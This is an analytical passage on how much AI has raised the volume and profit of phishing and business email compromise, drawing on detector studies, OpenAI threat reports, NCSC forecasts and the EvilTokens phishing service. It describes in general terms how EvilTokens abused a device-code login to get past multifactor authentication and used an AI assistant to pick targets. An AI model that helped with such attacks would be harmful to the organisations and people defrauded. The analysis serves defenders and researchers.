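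### Why AI authorship is not uplift

Uplift is how much more attackers achieve with AI than without it. Suppose a spammer who used to write emails by hand starts using ChatGPT and sends the same number to the same people. The share of the spammer's emails written by AI rises to 100%, but the spammer may get no more clicks or money than before. Legitimate senders have been switching too. The security company Mimecast ran a detector on email in general and also found AI-written messages increasing (*How ChatGPT Upended Email*).

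The share of phishing that AI writes still limits how much of a surge AI writing could explain. That limit is highest if criminals would have sent none of the AI-written emails without AI. Even then, AI would have to write 93% of all phishing to multiply the total by nearly fourteen. Hao and colleagues put AI's share of spam at 51% a year and a half after SlashNext's period ended, which would mean AI at most doubled the volume. Their figure for BEC was 14%, which would mean an increase of at most about 16%, and BEC made up 68% of the phishing emails SlashNext caught, by its own classification.

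The true shares would have to be far higher than these estimates for AI writing to explain SlashNext's figure. The estimates are minimums, however, and come from another company's customers. AI could also add volume in other ways, such as by helping criminals build fake websites.

The same reasoning applies to Hoxhunt's December figures. If every extra AI-written email came on top of the usual human-written ones, the amount of phishing getting past filters would have slightly more than doubled. Baker and Cartier report that several security chiefs felt inundated over the holidays, but publish only shares, not totals, and the shares would be the same if AI templates had replaced older ones. APWG's count of phishing sites rose by less than 3% from November to December.

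Criminals can also benefit from AI even if it writes only a small share of their text. Baker and Cartier note that their method misses AI used to research targets or write code. If a criminal used AI for both but wrote the final email themselves, neither study would detect the AI use.

Criminals' use of AI text suggests modest gains so far. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that the AI-written emails were more formal and grammatical than human-written ones, but no more urgent. Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly improving their writing "rather than altering attack strategies". AI helps criminals who write English badly, but in the Braunschweig trial a generic AI email drew no more clicks than a competent human one.

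Attackers also used AI to write many versions of the same email. This may be the more valuable use, because a filter that blocks one version can miss another. Barracuda thinks attackers are testing which versions get through. The study cannot show whether they succeed, because it includes only emails that Barracuda detected.

AI use is lowest in business email compromise (BEC), where a message has to be tailored to its victim. Channel Insider quoted Cidon as saying that people still wrote the vast majority of these emails, although the AI share was rising steadily. According to the economic argument, cheaper writing should matter little for BEC or bulk mail and most for tailored emails to ordinary people.

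There is little sign of well-personalized emails in real phishing. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* sampled 6,000 emails reported to APWG and classified 3,937 as spear phishing. Only 8.6% of those counted as personalized, compared with at least 75% of the study's AI-generated emails. Baker and Cartier found automatic personalization fairly common but poor. Some emails had unfilled template blanks, so the recipient saw "##victimdomain##" instead of their company's name, and such mistakes became no rarer during 2025.

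## What do investigators of real attacks find?

Threat intelligence reports describe real attackers, using evidence from incident investigations, platform accounts and criminal forums. They show criminals using AI in many parts of phishing, mostly to do familiar work faster and more cheaply. It is harder to establish how much more they steal as a result, because the AI companies that see criminals' requests rarely learn whether a victim paid, and the banks and police that see the payments rarely learn who or what wrote the email.

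### What OpenAI sees

OpenAI investigates and bans accounts that misuse ChatGPT. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes attackers who fitted AI into their existing methods "rather than building new workflows around AI". One was a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to work more efficiently and make fewer mistakes. *Scam operations* (2025), also from OpenAI, describes networks probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria that used ChatGPT for scam scripts, impersonation and translation, and to keep victims engaged.

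The clearest phishing case involved spies rather than fraudsters. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of accounts that used ChatGPT to help with phishing and scripting. Their activity overlapped with that of known hacking groups and matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. At least one account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. This links the account to real attacks, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT wrote those messages or whether anyone fell for them.

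A later case is more relevant to the economics because it involves the labour of talking to victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that a network in Cambodia posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia. The scammers typed some prompts into ChatGPT by hand and also ran an automated chatbot, a combination that OpenAI called unusual. Most of the scam networks OpenAI caught were therefore probably still using people to run their conversations in early 2026, although Schneier and Raghavan expected language models to help scammers most by making conversation cheap.

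APWG reports that the security company Fortra saw more "two-step" phishing in the second quarter of 2026. In this method, the attacker opens with an ordinary business enquiry and sends a link only to people who reply. Answering each reply takes effort, so automation would make the method more attractive. However, Fortra doesn't attribute the increase to AI, and attackers may simply be using the method because it is good at getting past filters that look for suspicious links.

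OpenAI can observe only its own users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that attackers seldom stick to one platform and may use different AI models at different stages. A criminal who runs an open model on a private computer would not show up in OpenAI's cases. Those cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers, and they may miss the most automated phishing operations.

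### Has "limited uplift" held up?

In an influential assessment in February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI described state hackers' experiments with language models as "early-stage, incremental moves" (quoted in O'Neill and Heiding, 2025, *AI-Enhanced Social Engineering Will Reshape the Cyber Threat Landscape*). The hackers came from Russia, North Korea, Iran and China and were using the models to write malicious code and gather intelligence, so the assessment is weak evidence about criminals who phish for money. By May 2025, O'Neill and Heiding could cite a newer OpenAI report with several cases of attackers using AI in real operations.

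The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber-security agency, draws on classified intelligence, which outsiders cannot check, as well as industry, academic and public sources. Its *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, forecast how much AI would help different attackers over the following two years. Its scale runs from "minimal uplift" through "moderate uplift" and "uplift" to "significant uplift".

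| Attackers | Phishing and other deception | Malware and exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | Uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift |
| Other capable states, organized crime groups | Uplift | Minimal uplift |
| Novice criminals, hackers for hire, activists | Significant uplift (from low base) | Moderate uplift (from low base) |

The NCSC's phrase "limited uplift" referred to malware, software flaws and moving through a network after a break-in, so it doesn't support the view that AI barely helps phishers. The NCSC expected more uplift for phishing. It judged that AI would help attackers primarily with deception, and that novices would "almost certainly" gain significantly at spear phishing.

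The 2024 assessment also proposed testing its forecast by looking for increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks, which would indicate that attackers had used AI effectively. This test is too easy to pass for phishing, because one busy gang or a supply of free web domains can also raise the volume.

In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* still predicted that AI would increase attacks through existing techniques, including deception. But the agency now expected the most significant development to come from finding and exploiting software flaws. HSToday reports much the same emphasis in the agency's 2025 annual review. Neither account gives a figure for phishing.

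The forecast about software flaws soon came true. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes how the attackers use software that directs AI agents to search all of an organization's internet-facing systems for weaknesses and try to exploit them. The weaknesses were already known, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent.

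Johnson also reports an example from Argentina, which an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike described at a conference. The attacker picked a healthcare organization and asked the agent to find a way in, without saying how. Ninety minutes later, the agent had found and exploited a flaw.

The agents attack software without having to deceive an employee, so these attacks aren't phishing, and the NCSC's warning isn't evidence that phishing has increased. Easier hacking could even reduce phishing if criminals find it easier to break into a server than to fool someone with access to it. But the warning does show how soon a statement that attacks have not risen can go out of date.

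Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks* (November 2026) reports that the NCSC still lists deception among the activities that AI makes more efficient. The NCSC has not reported a marked rise in AI-assisted phishing to match the one in hacking. This is weaker evidence that no such rise occurred than it would be for hacking, because AI agents that probe thousands of systems generate a lot of activity that defenders can detect, while a well-written email looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it.

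### "No new capability" and "much cheaper" can both be true

Much of the disagreement about AI and phishing comes from assuming that "no new capability" means "little effect". *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's November warning, which said that the hacking tools "provide no new capability" to a typical attacker but contribute to "an uplift in capability". Both statements can be true because the agents use techniques that human attackers already had, but work faster, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale.

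The economic argument that AI will increase phishing depends only on lower costs. In the corrected version of Heiding and colleagues' profit model, the AI email does nothing that the human expert's email could not do, but tailoring becomes profitable when a victim yields about $8, down from about $112. An attacker would therefore have reason to tailor messages to people who were not worth the effort before, but an investigator who compared the emails would find no new technique.

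Microsoft's *Protecting organizations from AI-assisted executive impersonation and invoice fraud* (2026) shows that the technique of business email compromise (BEC) need not change much when attackers use AI. It examines a campaign that impersonated executives and sent fake invoices to finance teams to obtain bank transfers. Scripted Sparrow, the largest BEC group Fortra tracks, also sends fake invoices and uses the names of executives, and APWG's account of the group never mentions AI.

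What counts as a new capability also depends on the attacker. AI gives someone who can't write good English an ability that a fluent fraudster already has, which is why the NCSC forecast that novices would gain the most. O'Neill and Heiding cite North Korean hackers, whose poor language has given them away in the past. In the 2016 theft from Bangladesh Bank, a misspelling of "foundation" in the payment instructions stopped part of the theft. The hackers had already broken in by then, so better English would have helped them take the money rather than get access.

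### When something other than text is scarce

Lower costs increase profits only to the extent that the cheaper item was a large part of the cost. If research and writing make up a share *s* of an attacker's total costs, and AI reduces that part by a fraction *r*, total costs fall by

s × r.

O'Neill and Heiding estimate that automation may cut the cost of spear phishing by up to 99% at scale. But if writing and research make up only a tenth of a fraud's total cost, saving 99% on them lowers that total by less than 10%.

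Scripted Sparrow, a gang operating from Nigeria, South Africa and Türkiye, sends companies invoices for executive coaching that never took place. To make the payment look approved, it includes a forged email exchange between the coaching firm and one of the company's executives. The same story can work on almost any company with only the names changed, so AI has little tailoring to automate.

The gang also needs bank accounts to receive the payments. Fortra found that it controls a vast network of mule accounts, mostly at US banks, and has numerous money mules in the United States and Canada. Banks close accounts that they link to fraud, so a gang needs a continuing supply of mules. Opening a thousand more bank accounts is harder for a language model than writing a thousand more invoices, which takes minutes.

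If a gang already persuades as many victims to pay as its mules can handle, cheaper emails would save it money, but victims would lose no more than before. The saving per theft is $82, the difference between the profit model's break-even values for the expert's email ($89) and AI's ($7). That is 60% of the model's $136 payoff, but only about 0.1% of $61,732, the average sum that Fortra saw BEC attackers request by wire transfer in the second quarter of 2026. If BEC emails convert a tenth as often as the model assumes, the saving rises to about $820, still little more than 1% of that sum.

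Mules are less of a limit on smaller frauds. In just over half of the BEC attempts Fortra examined that quarter, criminals asked for gift cards, which they can use or resell without a bank account. They asked for cryptocurrency in 6% and a wire transfer in only 17%, and they tried to divert an employee's wages in 10%. If mules were scarce, criminals could therefore ask for gift cards or cryptocurrency instead, though they might have to accept smaller sums.

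AI might also make mules easier to find. Some are recruited through fake job offers, which language models write well. Crane Authentication, an APWG member, saw more job scams by email and on social media in the same quarter, but suggested that the job market or the wider economy might explain the increase. It did not say how many of the scams were meant to recruit mules.

The amount of money attackers request is a poor measure of how much they steal. Fortra found that the number of wire-transfer attacks rose by 88% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and the average request rose by 45%, so attackers asked for about 2.7 times as much money in total. But a gang can put one account number on thousands of invoices, so its requests can grow much faster than the amount it can collect. Fortra attributes much of the increase in attacks to Scripted Sparrow.

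### EvilTokens, the best case for real uplift

The strongest evidence that AI has helped phishers comes from EvilTokens, a service that sold phishing tools to other criminals from February 2026. Customers paid $1,500 to join and $500 a month for 44 ready-made email themes, hosting for the fake pages and an AI assistant. Microsoft found that by September the service had compromised more than 12,000 inboxes at over 10,000 organizations (IntelFusions, *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes*, 2026). Microsoft then got a court's permission to take it offline, and London police arrested two men (Greig, *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*, 2026).

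Customers got into the inboxes by abusing a login method for smart TVs, printers and other devices without a proper keyboard. The device shows a short code, which its owner enters in a browser on a phone or computer to approve the login. EvilTokens requested a code from Microsoft, showed it to the victim on a fake page and opened Microsoft's real login page. The victim entered the code there, which approved the attacker's login. The attacker didn't need a password, and multifactor authentication (a second check, such as a code sent to a phone) didn't help because the victim approved the login on Microsoft's own site.

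This trick works whether a person or an AI writes the email. One subject line Microsoft observed, "Action Required: Password Expiration", could have come from a phishing email of any year. State hackers have used the same login method. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) attributes the attacks to a combination of AI-assisted emails, automated infrastructure and the theft of login tokens. We cannot tell from the total of 12,000 inboxes how many the service would have reached without AI.

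A widely repeated growth figure has the same problem. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'Organised crime operating like a tech startup'*, attributes a 1,380% increase in "AI-enabled attacks" in 2026 to the EvilTokens group. Arslan (2026), in *Phishing-as-a-Service Kits*, links a surge of the same size to abuse of the login codes. If Arslan is right, the number mostly measures the spread of a way around multifactor authentication. A percentage for EvilTokens alone would mean little anyway, because the service had only begun in February and almost any growth from such a small start looks enormous.

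AI probably made more difference after the break-in. The assistant sorted the compromised users and picked out those in finance, executive or administrative roles. Customers then mapped the organization's structure while their stolen access still worked. Microsoft, quoted by Woollacott (2026) in *Microsoft takes down ‘EvilTokens’ hacker service that used AI*, said the AI helped decide "who to target, who to impersonate" and how best to exploit the victims. Herley had argued that targeted attackers need to see who has money. EvilTokens let attackers break into many accounts first and look for the valuable ones afterwards.

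In 2024, the NCSC predicted both parts of this business. It expected AI to help attackers pick out valuable material by summarizing data quickly, and thought it almost certain that capable groups would sell AI tools to anyone willing to pay.

A rough calculation suggests that speed mattered more than wages. Reading the 12,000 inboxes at an hour each would take one person about six years of full-time work, but at the global average wage it would cost only $27,000, less than half the average BEC wire request. The attackers could therefore have afforded to hire readers, but the readers might have been too slow. In some intrusions, the attacker registered a new device within ten minutes to keep access for longer. In others, the attacker waited hours, so speed cannot always have been essential.

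The price of an EvilTokens subscription gives some idea of what criminals thought the service was worth. One successful wire transfer of average size would pay for ten years, while a customer who made $136 per victim would need 34 victims to cover the first six months. The service therefore suited criminals who were after company money, and the economic argument implies that cheap writing helps those criminals least. They may have valued the help with finding the right person, or just a reliable way past multifactor authentication.

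Roberts (2026), in *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind ‘EvilTokens’*, reports that the network defrauded businesses including real estate firms, banks and healthcare providers. The case shows that AI took over skilled work in real attacks, but we can't tell from it how much AI added to the criminals' income without a total for the money stolen and results from a similar service that lacked the AI assistant.

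### What reported losses can show

Victims in the United States reported losing more than $3 billion to BEC in 2025, according to FBI figures cited by APWG, which notes that many losses go unreported. The total includes thefts committed with and without AI.

Hao and colleagues estimate that AI wrote at least 14% of BEC emails in April 2025. Applying that share to those losses would link about $420 million to AI-written emails, assuming they cause the same average loss as human-written ones. The true AI share may have been higher. AI would still have added less than the amount linked to it, since many of the same criminals would have sent an email anyway.

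Complaints to the FBI are an even less direct measure. O'Neill and Heiding cite a rise in reported phishing attacks from around 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023. They call this growth of more than 216%, but their figures give an increase of about 160%. ChatGPT was available for only the last year of that period, so we can't tell from the two totals how much of the increase came after criminals could use it.
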